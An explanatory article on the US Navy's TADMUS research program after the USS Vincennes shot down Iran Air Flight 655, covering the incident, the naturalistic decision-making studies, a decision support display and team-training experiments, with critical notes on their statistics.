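# TADMUS: the US Navy's research on tactical decision making under stress after the USS Vincennes shootdown

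## What happened aboard the USS Vincennes, and what did the Navy set out to study?

Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) was a US Navy research program that ran from about 1990 to 1999. Its researchers studied how officers aboard a warship judge an approaching aircraft that they cannot identify, and tried to improve those judgments with a new display and new training methods. The program followed an accident on 3 July 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board.

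The fullest official account of that decision is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty wrote it in under four weeks, using testimony and the magnetic tapes from the ship's computers. His opinions on blame call for some caution because he served on the staff of US Central Command, which the Vincennes was operating under. The tape data are much less of a concern, because engineers at a Navy weapons laboratory extracted them and they do not make the crew look good.

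### Seven minutes in the combat information center

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that joins radar, computers, displays and missiles. The crew operated it from the combat information center (CIC), the room where they read the sensor data and the captain decided whether to fire. Captain Will Rogers, the commanding officer (CO), sat there with the tactical action officer (TAO), who directs the fight. Aegis numbers every aircraft or vessel it follows, and sailors call each one a track. Large screens in front of the senior officers showed the tracks as symbols on a map but could not show altitude as it changed. To see that, an officer had to select the track and check the character read-out, a small text display on his console that gave range, altitude, speed and identification codes.

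Rogers had reasons to expect an attack. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had fired missiles into the frigate USS Stark, killing 37 sailors. The Stark's captain had judged the aircraft harmless and held his fire. Afterwards commanders in the Gulf received new rules of engagement (the orders that govern when a ship may warn, target or fire on a contact) and were reminded that they did not have to wait to be shot at. Iran had recently moved F-14s to the airfield at Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of something unusual over the Fourth of July weekend.

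On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on the Vincennes's helicopter. At about 10:13 local time, the Vincennes and the frigate USS Montgomery opened fire on two groups of boats. Four minutes later, Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civil and military aircraft. The flight was 27 minutes late. The Vincennes's radar detected it 47 nautical miles away and heading for the ship, and an operator labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy".

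About two minutes later the ship began sending radio warnings, first on the military distress frequency and then on the civil one. Nobody answered. Fogarty thought the airline pilot, busy with the climb and air traffic control, was probably not listening. In the next minute a report of an F-14 spread through the CIC over the internal voice circuits. At nearly the same moment one of the ship's two main guns jammed, and the TAO turned the ship hard at 30 knots to keep the other gun aimed at the boats. Books and loose equipment fell from the desks and consoles.

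Rogers told the task force commander that he meant to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The commander agreed, on condition that Rogers warn it first. One officer who had watched the aircraft's altitude slowly rise jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Rogers did not fire at 20 miles. He then received reports that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. When it was about 10 miles away, he turned the firing key. Two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, while it was still climbing and inside its assigned airway.

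General George Crist, the head of Central Command, counted seven minutes and five seconds from first detection to the decision to fire. He calculated that Rogers knew of a possible air threat for about four of those minutes and had less than one minute to decide. Fogarty counted seven minutes and eight seconds from detection to the missiles' impact, and three minutes and 40 seconds from Rogers's first awareness of the track to his decision. The two totals cannot both be exact. They are only three seconds apart, but the airliner flew about two miles between launch and impact, which would have taken about 20 seconds.

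Another frigate, USS Sides, was following the same aircraft from about 18 miles away. Its captain judged the aircraft to be no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship and was giving off no radar signals. Two of his crew recalled taking it for an airliner. The comparison with Rogers is not quite fair, since the aircraft was flying toward the Vincennes and the Sides was not in the gunfight. But it does show that a crew could see the available signals without concluding that the aircraft was an F-14.

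### One military code and a descent that never happened

The F-14 report came from a single reading on the Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) system. A ship sends a radio query, and the aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Only military aircraft answer in Mode II, while civil and military aircraft both use Mode III. The ship's computers only ever recorded Flight 655 answering with Mode III code 6760, which the control tower had assigned to it. But the identification supervisor, using a separate IFF indicator, saw Mode II code 1100, and the ship had intelligence linking this code to Iranian F-14s.

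Fogarty's explanation depends on the indicator's range gate, the patch of sky from which it accepted answers. An operator had to move the gate by hand to follow a selected track. The supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, during which its symbol moved toward the ship but the gate stayed over the airfield. That morning, the air near the sea surface was also trapping radio waves and carrying them farther than usual, an effect known as ducting. A military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could therefore have answered the interrogation, and the supervisor would have credited the answer to the airliner. This is a good reconstruction, but it is unconfirmed because nobody identified the aircraft that sent the code.

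The altitude error is harder to explain. The tapes recorded the aircraft climbing continuously from takeoff to impact. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed track data over the internal circuit, reported that it was descending, though his own read-out would have shown it climbing. The senior anti-air warfare officer beside Rogers passed the report on without looking at the read-out in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified. Rogers did not normally use his own read-out because he thought his operators were better trained to read one, and he had his screen set to the gunboats.

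The discrepancy between the tapes and the testimony puzzled Fogarty, so he sent for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who reached Bahrain after the formal hearing had closed. They suggested scenario fulfillment, in which a person who expects a certain event misperceives the data as fitting it. In Fogarty's words, the coordinator had distorted the data in "an unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario". The coordinator was sure that an F-14 was attacking, so he expected it to dive.

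This explanation is plausible, but two doctors put it together afterwards, and it concerns one man on one morning. Fogarty offered a more ordinary alternative in the same report. The coordinator may have called out only ranges, which were falling, and his listeners may have mistaken them for altitudes, or he may have confused range with altitude on his read-out. Three other crewmen also believed the aircraft was descending, but Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted whether they had reached that belief independently.

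The senior officers also disagreed about how much the error mattered. Crist thought that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft had come from a partly military airfield, flown straight at the ship and not responded to any warning. He also argued that without the IFF code the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Fogarty, however, thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer data alone.

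### Two endorsements and a congressional inquiry

Fogarty recommended that the Navy take no disciplinary action and that it study the effects of stress on people who work with systems such as Aegis. As his report went up the chain of command, each superior attached an endorsement, a formal comment that could approve, reject or add to its contents.

Crist approved the study and also suggested a program to test how stress affects command and control aboard complex warships. It would build measures of human performance into battle simulations, so that researchers could see what happens to the players at peak overload. Crowe and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had visited a mock-up of the Aegis consoles, and it seemed to them that a captain needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest. In his addition to the U.S. Department of Defense report, Crowe asked for "additional human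 engineering" of the displays, with the vital data on the large screen so that officers need not look back and forth between displays. This request is slightly at odds with his view that the altitude error had probably not been decisive. When Carlucci presented the findings to the press on 19 August, he promised psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

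Crist's simulations and Crowe's displays closely resemble the research program that followed, but the program's own researchers credited Congress, which held an inquiry that included a hearing on human factors. *Eye Tracking in Tactical Decision Making Environments* (Morrison, Marshall and colleagues, 1997) reports two of the inquiry's conclusions: stress from the gunboat fight may have harmed decisions in the CIC, and neither scientists nor system designers knew enough about such effects to deal with them. *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer* (McCarthy, Johnston and Paris) traces the program to both the Vincennes and the Stark. The Stark matters to the research because a remedy that only made captains slower to fire would have prevented the Vincennes disaster but led to more like the Stark's.

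### The program

The first sponsor was the Office of Naval Technology, which drew up a program plan for fiscal year 1990, beginning in October 1989. Later papers name the Office of Naval Research as sponsor. The best evidence for the end date is *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, a June 1999 paper by Johnston, Paris and Smith. It divides the program into a first seven years, spent on displays and training separately, and a last two years, spent on their combined effect. The final experiment was still under way when the paper was written.

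Two Navy laboratories shared the work, with San Diego leading on displays and decision support and Orlando on training. Martin Tolcott, a specialist in military decision aids, chaired the advisory board. In a paper that Collyer (1992) reprinted in *The 27th International Applied Military Psychology Symposium*, he observed that most recent aids suited planning better than fast combat, because they needed inputs that nobody has time to type while under attack.

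In the same volume, Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas of the Orlando laboratory, with Jeffrey Grossman of San Diego, laid out five lines of work: defining the decision task and finding ways to measure performance, establishing how stress degrades performance, and developing principles for training, for decision support and for displays. The program's name could be misunderstood, so Riffenburgh (1991) clarified in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Program Study* that the aim was to help people decide well in stressful situations, not to make the situations less stressful.

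### A six-seat simulator, and what counted as stress

The experiments needed a CIC where teams could make mistakes safely. *Decision Making Evaluation Facility for Tactical Teams* (Hutchins and Duffy, 1992) described the simulator that the program built for this, called DEFTT. To save time, the engineers adapted an existing trainer for antisubmarine crews. DEFTT linked six personal computers to a control station, where an experimenter ran the scenario and adjusted it in response to the team's actions. The simulated ship was a cruiser of the Vincennes's class. The six seats were for the CO, the TAO, the anti-air warfare coordinator, the tactical information coordinator, the identification supervisor and the electronic warfare supervisor, who looks for radar signals from other craft. The system logged their actions and recorded their voice circuits, while confederates played everyone else,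 from the battle group commander to foreign pilots.

The DEFTT laboratory included both posts from which the false reports had come in 1988. It had no seat for the coordinator of air defense for the whole force, an additional post held by the officer who had relayed the report of a descent to Rogers.

Riffenburgh described a first set of nine short scenarios in the Middle East, with airliners, neutral ships and possible attackers in the same waters. In one, the team escorts the command ship USS La Salle. An aircraft appears from behind Iran's mountains and ignores all challenges. The pilot then sends a distress call, claiming to be an Iraqi escaping from internment in Iran. At 32 miles, the aircraft has dropped to 5,000 feet and is heading for the La Salle, and the team has its last chance to react.

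Such a problem has no agreed answer, so scoring was difficult from the start. Riffenburgh proposed having a panel of experienced officers rate how much each decision mattered and how good each possible choice was, then multiplying the two ratings to get a "worth". The scores would cover a team's understanding of its mission, its reading of the situation and its choice of action, each compared with the best possible score. For example, if the panel considered one part of the mission most important, a team that rated that part 10 out of 10 for importance would earn 10 points, a team that rated it 9 would earn 7, and a team that dismissed it altogether would lose points. Riffenburgh admitted that the methods for collecting these data were untried. The panel's choices, he made clear, would show what trained officers typically do, which is not necessarily right, so the scoring would reward any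 bad habit that experienced crews shared.

That left the stress itself. After interviews with Navy crews, Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Grossman looked for stressors that they could produce reliably, safely and ethically, and Collyer printed their list:

- For workload, they would increase the number of tasks that an operator had to do at once. For time pressure, a suspicious aircraft would first appear closer to the ship.
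- For uncertainty, they would withhold information about a contact's intent, for instance by leaving out an IFF mode.
- Tapes would feed extra relevant messages into the operators' headsets, or play unrelated CIC chatter in the background.
- Longer sessions would produce fatigue.

In the DEFTT scenarios, the researchers mainly varied workload and ambiguity (uncertain or conflicting information about a track). Both were present aboard the Vincennes, and both are easy to control. Because these are properties of the task, "stress" in the program's results mostly means that a problem was crowded, hurried or unclear. The three researchers included the threat of hostile engagement in their description of a real CIC but, understandably, did not manipulate it.

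## How did Aegis commanders make decisions, and did a new display help them?

Before the San Diego researchers could design a display, they had to find out how officers judge a track. Their main evidence came from interviews with 31 experienced Aegis crew members, reported in *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center* (Kaempf, Miller and Wolf, 1993). The interviewers used the Critical Decision method, which takes a person back through a real incident one decision at a time. They collected accounts of 14 incidents from the fleet, in which the analysts found 183 decisions.

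*Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) classified just over half of these, 103, as assessments of the situation, such as what an aircraft was or what its pilot intended. For about 87% of the assessments, officers used feature matching, which means recognizing a situation by its resemblance to earlier ones. For the other 13% they used story generation, building an explanation for incomplete or seemingly conflicting facts. The remaining 80 decisions were about what to do. Officers meant only 20 of them to end the incident, and the others to get more information (14), manage the ship's resources (22) or gain a better tactical position (24). They recognized a suitable action in 95% of these cases and compared several options in only 5%.

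Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, gave slightly different figures for the same study, with 12% for story generation and a 94% to 6% split for actions. The differences are trivial, since reclassifying one decision out of 80 is enough to turn 95% into 94%. But they also described the 94% more narrowly, as recognizing which tactics applied under the rules of engagement. If so, part of the result may reflect Navy procedure rather than how officers naturally think, because standing orders had already narrowed the options and left them with little to compare.

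There are other reasons to be cautious about the percentages. They are based on what people remembered, sorted into categories from the theory the study ended up supporting. An officer who briefly weighed two options might not recall doing so. The percentages also describe how officers made judgments but don't measure how often those judgments were correct.

### Deciding by recognition

The theory was the psychologist Gary Klein's recognition-primed decision model. He described it in a chapter of *Decision Making in Action* (1993), which he edited with Judith Orasanu and colleagues. The model is part of naturalistic decision making, the study of how experienced people such as firefighters and emergency room staff make decisions in their normal work.

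In Klein's model, an expert compares the features of a situation with patterns in memory. A good enough match reminds him of plausible goals, the cues to watch, what should happen next, and an action that has worked before. In the simplest case, he takes that action. In a harder case, he first imagines carrying it out to look for problems. If he finds any, he changes the action or drops it for the next most typical one. He considers one option at a time and takes the first that is good enough.

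In older theories, a decision maker was supposed to list every option, choose and weight the dimensions that mattered, score every option on each dimension and add up the results. Nobody could do this in the four minutes or less that Captain Rogers had. Klein (2008) therefore counts any commitment to a course of action as a decision if plausible alternatives exist, even if the person never thought of them.

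The program took its account of story generation from Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie's research on jurors, who turn trial evidence into a narrative and then look for the verdict that fits it. Officers do something similar when the data on a track conflict.

Fast recognition is risky because matching a situation to a familiar pattern creates expectations, which may be wrong. Scenario fulfillment, the doctors' explanation for the false altitude reports aboard the Vincennes, looks very much like Klein's process starting from the wrong pattern. A display that only sped up recognition might have sped up such errors too.

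### What went wrong in the simulator

Hutchins and Kowalski (1993), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, ran ten teams through three scenarios each in the DEFTT simulator to see where officers had trouble with existing displays. An expert observed each run and noted the errors, much as Navy instructors do after an exercise. There were 148 errors, about five per run. In 33 of them, the largest group, the team lost the tactical picture. In 21, nobody acted on a message from within the team, and in 15 the team was slow to notice or respond to a suspicious track. In one scenario, people repeatedly gave a neutral aircraft's track number when they meant an aircraft they had declared hostile, including in orders to act against a possible threat.

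These were pilot sessions, and the counts are rough. Some errors occurred because the teams didn't know the consoles, and teams improved as they went along. The junior members also varied widely in skill, which affected how well the CO and TAO could perform. The researchers therefore put trained confederates in the other four seats and tested only the two senior officers.

Six CO and TAO pairs then worked through four scenarios of about 25 minutes, each with 11 to 14 suspicious tracks. Hutchins and colleagues counted only "tactically significant" errors, those that could lead to deaths or serious political embarrassment. The mean was 14 and the range was nine to 22. The pairs took only about half of the actions that the rules of engagement required. Most errors were omissions, such as doing nothing when an approaching aircraft was close enough to fire, so the typical error was closer to the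 Stark's failure to defend itself than to the Vincennes's shootdown of an airliner. The only two incorrect engagements were of Mirage F-1 fighters. The raters marked them as errors because the officers had skipped identification or warnings, not necessarily because the aircraft were the wrong targets.

Many of the mistakes looked like failures of memory. Morrison and colleagues described officers who recalled track 7003 as 7033, attributed a warning to the wrong track, or remembered an aircraft as descending when it was climbing. The altitude errors resembled the one made aboard the Vincennes, even though these officers were in a laboratory and not under fire. Some officers kept their first assessment regardless of later information, or judged a track by old intelligence and by how similar tracks had behaved.

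The researchers attributed the errors to limited memory and attention. That is a reasonable inference from the pattern of errors, but they did not measure memory directly. Officers certainly had to remember a lot when using the existing consoles. To notice a descent, an officer had to remember that a track had been at 14,000 feet a minute earlier, read that it was now at 10,000 and subtract, often while cycling through three or four tracks.

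### A display that leaves the decision to the captain

The decision support system (DSS) was meant to do this remembering and subtracting while leaving judgments to the CO and TAO. Its designers wanted to "support rather than aid (automate) decision making" by presenting the ship's existing data in a more useful form.

They stopped there partly because, they argued, automated aids could not capture everything an experienced officer knows and no programmer could anticipate every contingency. Officers who had tried early versions also wanted to see the raw data before deciding to engage. In a companion paper, *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison added an argument from display research. A "command" display shows the user what to do, while a "status" display shows what is going on. Someone given only a command has to infer the reasons for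 it, and an officer will want those reasons before firing a missile. Earlier experiments had found that people understood a system's state more accurately with status displays.

In 1993 Hutchins and Kowalski planned for the DSS to filter out ordinary traffic and show only tracks of possible interest, but by 1996 the designers had decided against filtering. The DSS still ranked the tracks, labelled each one as a threat or non-threat and prompted officers to act, but it never chose or carried out an engagement.

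The track profile is the module most relevant to the altitude problem. When an officer selects an aircraft, the module shows it from the side, plotting its altitude against its distance from the ship, and replays its past path. It also draws the weapons ranges of the aircraft and the ship, so the officer can see whether each is within range of the other. In the later version of the DSS, every character read-out also has a small arrow showing whether the aircraft is climbing, level or descending.

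The response manager is directly below the profile and uses the same distance scale. Each planned action, such as a warning or radar jamming, has a bar marking the earliest and latest points at which it would be effective. A pointer moves along the scale as the aircraft approaches. The designers intended the response manager to address all the omissions in the baseline tests. The two 1996 papers disagree about whether the version they tested also showed which actions the crew had already taken. Hutchins and colleagues described color coding for this purpose, whereas Morrison and colleagues wrote that the DSS gave no such information.

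The basis for assessment module is for tracks that do not fit a familiar pattern. For each hypothesis, such as that the aircraft is a threat, it lists the evidence for and against, and the assumptions an officer must accept to believe it. One assumption might be that the aircraft is carrying a weapon, which the CO could check by sending a friendly aircraft to look. The designers hoped that showing contrary evidence would make officers less likely to cling to their first impression. This module comes closest to addressing the danger in fast recognition, but it helps only if someone has time to read it.

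A priority list ranks the tracks and shows the next action and latest alert for each, so that an officer does not focus entirely on one aircraft. In the later version, the list became a row of buttons that reorder as priorities change.

The version that officers tested had one more module, the comparison to norms. Colored squares showed how well a track's speed, altitude and other features matched those of known threats. This was literal feature matching, but the officers did not much like it or use it as intended, and the designers dropped it. The failure counts slightly against the idea that a display should copy the way experts think. An officer who already recognizes patterns may have more use for a clear picture of the data than for a computer's rating of the match.

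### Flight 655 on the track profile

The plot described here is the author's illustration and does not come from a TADMUS experiment. It uses five points from the Vincennes's tapes, as given in the U.S. Department of Defense report.

| Distance from ship (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | Average climb since previous point (feet per mile) |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 2,500 | – |
| 34 | 6,160 | 366 |
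| 25 | 8,400 | 249 |
| 16 | 11,230 | 314 |
| 12 | 12,370 | 285 |

On the track profile, these points would form a line rising toward the ship by roughly 300 feet per mile. Rogers received reports that the aircraft was losing about 1,000 feet per mile. If it had begun that descent at 16 miles, it would have been at about 7,200 feet at 12 miles, more than 5,000 feet below its recorded altitude. Anyone who selected the track could have told the two paths apart without remembering any numbers.

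The other information would have been less reassuring. At 12 miles the aircraft was between 10,000 and 20,000 feet, where altitude alone is a poor guide to whether an aircraft is a threat, according to Hutchins and colleagues. Iran's Maverick missiles had a range of up to 13 miles, so a worst-case weapons envelope for the supposed F-14 would have included the Vincennes. The profile would have corrected the crew's mistake about the altitude trend but not their identification of the aircraft as an F-14. It is much harder to say whether that would have changed Rogers's decision.

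### Eight teams, with and without the display

Morrison and colleagues tested the DSS in DEFTT with eight teams of expert officers, again focusing on the CO and TAO. Each team ran four scenarios, two with the usual displays alone and two with the DSS added, for a total of 32 runs. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favor either condition, and gave each team two practice scenarios first. The test scenarios were peacekeeping missions in which many tracks appeared within a short time, and a good number of them were ambiguous.

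At three set points in each scenario, the researchers asked the CO and TAO which tracks concerned them most, then compared their answers with those of five independent experts. With the DSS, teams identified significantly more of the critical tracks at the early and middle points. At the late point the difference was not significant, perhaps because the dangerous tracks were by then obvious on any display. The early advantage still matters because a captain has more choices while an aircraft is far away.

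Teams with the DSS were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. Teams with and without it did not differ in how many tracks they warned or illuminated with fire-control radar. The researchers had expected teams with a better picture to delay these provocative steps. After seeing the result, they reported that several experts thought warnings and illuminations might be a poor measure, because a confident captain may reasonably hold off. This could be true, but explaining a missing effect should not count as a success for the display.

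Voice recordings showed that teams spoke less often when using the DSS, especially to exchange basic sensor data, presumably because they could read it for themselves. Who talked to whom did not change. In their abstract, the researchers also claimed significantly fewer messages to clarify the tactical situation, but their breakdown supports a weaker claim. Clarifying messages as a whole did not differ, though fewer of them concerned speed and altitude, electronic signals or the tactical picture. The share of talk about critical contacts rose slightly, but not significantly.

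Officers used the DSS and liked it. Observers who checked once a minute found them attending to it 66% of the time, mostly to the track summary, track profile and response manager. The officers rated its usefulness at 5.97 out of 7. They also asked for a map linked to the DSS, a longer priority list and the power to overrule its threat assessments. The designers used such suggestions in a second version, which a later experiment combined with training.

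The results are encouraging, but eight teams is a small sample. The test on sensor data appears to use 16 paired measurements, which would mean two from each team, and it only just reached significance (t = 2.16, where about 2.13 was needed). Two measurements from the same team are not really independent, so the test may overstate the evidence for the DSS. The people who built the display also ran the evaluation. They lacked the resources to test each module separately, so the experiment can't show whether most of the benefit came from the track profile, or whether the basis for assessment helped at all. The DSS was added to the old displays, so some of the benefit may have come simply from having the data on another screen.

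The biggest omission is that Morrison and colleagues did not report the number of mistaken engagements, the error that started the program, with or without the DSS. The officers rated the basis for assessment module highly for helping them avoid shooting at friendly or neutral aircraft, but that was their opinion. The measured improvement was in defending the ship on time, which would have helped the Stark.

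## Did training make teams perform better under stress?

The DSS served only the two senior officers, but some of the errors in the pilot runs came from poor communication across the whole team. Psychologists in Orlando developed training for everyone in the CIC. Cannon-Bowers and Salas collected much of their research in *Making Decisions Under Stress* (1998).

### What the training taught

Team adaptation and coordination training aimed to reduce the number of questions members of a busy team have to ask each other. Normally, an officer who needs a track's altitude asks for it and a colleague answers. The researchers wanted colleagues to pass on such information before anyone asked, a practice they called implicit coordination. It works only if members understand the situation in the same way and know what each other's jobs require.

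Trainees first learned to recognize signs of stress in the team and then to adapt to it, for example by helping an overloaded colleague. They watched scripted videos of good and bad teamwork and practiced in two simulator scenarios. In an extended version, the TAO also gave a situation report every three minutes, so the others needed to speak up only if they had relevant information that differed from it.

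Cross-training has a similar purpose. Team members learn about each other's jobs so that they know what information to pass on and can take over some of a colleague's work.

In team dimensional training, a team learns to correct itself by reviewing its performance in a structured debrief under four headings: information exchange, communication, supporting behavior, and initiative and leadership. In the version Johnston and colleagues described in 1999, observers wrote down good and poor examples during a scenario, and an instructor used them to help the team work out what to improve. After the next scenario, the member playing the commanding officer led the debrief with a blank form, so the team had to recall its own examples.

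Critical-thinking training focused on individual judgment, with officers practicing how to examine their own reasoning when they had to plan with incomplete information. The DSS's basis for assessment module was meant to help with the same problem, but the training did not require anyone to read another display during an attack.

Stress exposure training started with lessons on what stress is and how it affects performance. Trainees then learned coping skills and practiced them while instructors gradually introduced the stressors of the job. McCarthy and colleagues described a computer lesson in which the student plays the person responsible for the CIC's equipment, who has just lost the data link that supplies aircraft altitudes. In the first version, he shouts at his team and everyone gets upset. In the second, he relaxes his neck muscles, tells himself he can handle the problem and asks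 his colleagues what happened. He finds out that the link's frequency has changed and restores the connection. Students then choose their own stressful events and difficult teammates, try different coping strategies and record the effects.

McCarthy and colleagues wrote that stress exposure training, critical-thinking training and team leader training had been effective in trials, but they gave no figures. The results for adaptation and coordination training are much more detailed.

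### Twelve teams before and after training

Entin and Serfaty of Alphatech, a research contractor, tested this training in the DEFTT simulator. *Distinguishing the communication and coordination differences between superior and good teams* (Sperry, 1995) lists the participants as 59 military officers and one civilian, in 12 teams of five. Nobody played the CO. Half the participants were from the Navy's Surface Warfare Officers School in Newport, Rhode Island, and half from the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California. Seventeen had no time at sea, but every TAO had experience in that post.

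Four teams received the basic training, four received it with the situation reports added, and four were controls. Each team ran one low-stress and one high-stress scenario before the training, and another pair afterwards. The high-stress scenarios had more contacts and more ambiguity. Two observers at each site rated the teams from 1 to 7 on 12 aspects of performance and 15 aspects of teamwork.

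Green (1994) analyzed these ratings in *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance*. He had taken part in the experiment as a student at Monterey.

| Group (four teams each) | Performance before | Performance after | Teamwork before | Teamwork after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3.56 | 3.58 | 3.40 | 3.53 |
| Training | 3.56 | 4.28 | 3.54 | 4.26 |
| Training plus situation reports | 4.69 | 5.52 | 4.56 | 5.42 |

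The trained teams improved by 0.7 to 0.9 points on each scale, while the control teams barely changed. After adjusting for pre-training scores, Green found that training had a significant effect on both performance (p = 0.011) and teamwork (p = 0.008). He did not give effect sizes, but his sums of squares imply large ones. Training accounted for about 38% of the variation in performance that the earlier scores and the stress level did not explain (5.84 / (5.84 + 9.68)). For teamwork, the figure was 40%.

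These results are weaker than they look because Green treated the two scores that each team earned after training as independent, which gave him 24 scores from only 12 teams. In the extreme case where a team's two scores were always identical, the p-values would rise to about 0.15 and 0.13, and neither result would be significant. The correct values are probably between those and the ones he reported. The trained teams also had two extra practice scenarios, and Green did not describe any equivalent for the controls, so some of the improvement may have come from practice alone.

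The ratings have problems too. The observers listened to the teams over headphones, so they could presumably hear which TAOs gave regular situation reports. The teams in that group were more than a point ahead before their training, and Green did not test whether they improved more than the teams with basic training.

Observers at the same site agreed with each other fairly well, with a reliability coefficient of 0.79 out of 1, but Newport and Monterey had different observers. Green noticed that the Monterey observers gave higher scores on average and that the Newport scores were more spread out. Each group had two teams from each site, so a lenient pair of observers would not necessarily favor one kind of training. Green was still unsure how much of the difference between teams came from the observers, and recommended that Alphatech review how it chose and trained observers.

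### Was it the stress?

Green concluded that the experiment gave no clear answer about the effect of stress. He found no significant difference between the high-stress and low-stress scenarios in performance (p = 0.40) or teamwork (p = 0.39). He doubted that any experiment could reproduce the stress felt at sea. He also questioned the distinction between the scenarios, because one unidentified aircraft on a threatening course might worry a crew as much as a screen full of traffic.

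If training protects teams from stress, trained teams should outperform the controls by more in the high-stress scenarios than in the low-stress ones. Green's statistical model could not test this because it had separate terms for training and stress but no term for their interaction. In his graphs, the teams with basic training had a larger advantage over the controls under low stress, the opposite of what the researchers hoped for. The teams with situation reports had about the same advantage under both. Each group had only four teams, so both patterns are weak evidence.

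Sperry analyzed the same experiment and did find an effect of stress. In the high-stress scenarios, teams were less oriented toward teamwork, and their communication and coordination got worse. But he was comparing the four best teams with the three worst, leaving out the five in between, and he used counts of messages as well as ratings. The two theses do not directly contradict each other, because stress could make teams communicate worse without a detectable drop in their performance ratings. Sperry also found that the best teams had better teamwork, but this is not very informative, because the same observers rated both teamwork and overall performance.

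The situation reports give everyone the same picture, which is a danger when the TAO's picture is wrong. Sperry described an earlier Alphatech experiment in which feeding back the leader's assessment reduced the need for explicit coordination but increased the error rate. Green warned that the reports must not discourage subordinates from disagreeing, since one of them might have critical information. A team that passes on information without being asked will pass on mistakes just as quickly unless someone checks them. Aboard the Vincennes, the false report of a descent spread easily.

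### The final experiment

The program's last experiment combined training with the DSS. Johnston and colleagues planned to compare eight six-person teams that had the training and the DSS with eight control teams that had neither. Five other teams had used the DSS without the training in 1998, mainly to help the researchers refine their procedures. The participants were all experienced officers studying at the Newport school, and those who knew the CIC best played the CO and TAO. Each team would face four 30-minute air defense scenarios set in the Persian Gulf.

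Giving every TADMUS training method in full would have taken about 12½ hours, so the researchers cut the training to 5½. They had counted 77 learning objectives in the program's earlier work: 35 for decision making, 31 for teamwork and 11 for stress management. They gave priority to decision making and teamwork. This was a sensible way to save time, but it meant the program's final test largely left out stress management.

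The shortened training had three parts:

- A computer course of 2½ hours taught decision skills through short CIC scenes, with tests along the way.
- A 30-minute workshop introduced the four headings of team dimensional training.
- The team then spent 2½ hours on two practice scenarios, each with a briefing beforehand and a debrief afterwards.

In the debriefs, the instructor replayed the scenario on the DSS and paused it at difficult moments. For example, the rules of engagement required a team to verify that an approaching aircraft had left its own country's airspace before warning it, but in the Gulf an aircraft could be close enough to fire before it left that airspace. The team could stop the replay there and plan what to do next time. The replays also served as cross-training for the four junior members by showing them what the CO and TAO could see on their displays.

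This made good use of the DSS, but it meant that the experimental teams had both the display and the training. If they did better than the controls, the difference would include the effect of each and any extra benefit from combining them. The experimental teams also took part for two days and the controls for one. Separating the effects of the display and the training would have required a group with training alone, which the plan did not include. Comparison with the five teams that had only the DSS could help a little, but that group was small and took part earlier, while the researchers were still adjusting the procedure.

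Scoring was also difficult. Expert raters had to record whether and when a team took each action that a scenario called for, and Johnston and colleagues called getting them to agree "a major challenge". One reason was that teams often talked about what they planned to do but reported doing it only later, or not at all. The researchers therefore scored planning and execution separately for actions such as warnings and engagements. They also had the raters agree on how to judge each stage and keep detailed written criteria in a notebook. The 1999 paper does not report how much agreement improved.

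By June 1999, four teams in each of the two main groups had finished. *Application of Cognitive Load Theory to Develop a Measure* (Johnston, Fiore and colleagues, 2013) almost certainly reports the same experiment. All three people who wrote the 1999 plan co-wrote the paper, and its intervention also combined training with a decision support system. Each participant had four possible workload scores, which matches the four planned scenarios.

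### Team cognitive efficiency

The 2013 paper introduced a measure called team cognitive efficiency, which compares how well a team performed with how hard each member felt they were working. Participants rated their workload after each scenario using a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index. The researchers left out its question about the person's own performance because it doesn't measure workload.

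Performance and workload have different units, so the researchers standardized each score by converting it to the number of standard deviations above or below the average. They then subtracted standardized workload from standardized performance to get efficiency.

Suppose that the average performance score is 50 and the average workload score is 60, both with a standard deviation of 10. Three officers from different teams might score as follows:

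| Officer | Team performance | Own workload | Calculation | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 65 | 1.0 − 0.5 | +0.5 |
| B | 40 | 55 | −1.0 − (−0.5) | −0.5 |
| C | 50 | 45 | 0 − (−1.5) | +1.5 |

Officer A worked harder than average, but the team's performance more than made up for the extra effort. Officer C has the highest efficiency, even though C's team performed worse than A's. Efficiency can therefore rise because people find the work easier, even if their decisions don't improve. It is useful to know that a display makes the work easier, but a captain choosing between two displays would also want to see the performance scores.

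Mullins and Fiore (2025), in *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Trade-Offs in Human-Autonomy Teams*, summarized the 2013 results. Teams with decision support had positive efficiency scores and control teams had negative ones, and some roles benefited more than others. Fiore co-wrote both papers. Mullins and Fiore credited the technology, but the 2013 intervention also included training, so the summary still doesn't separate their effects.

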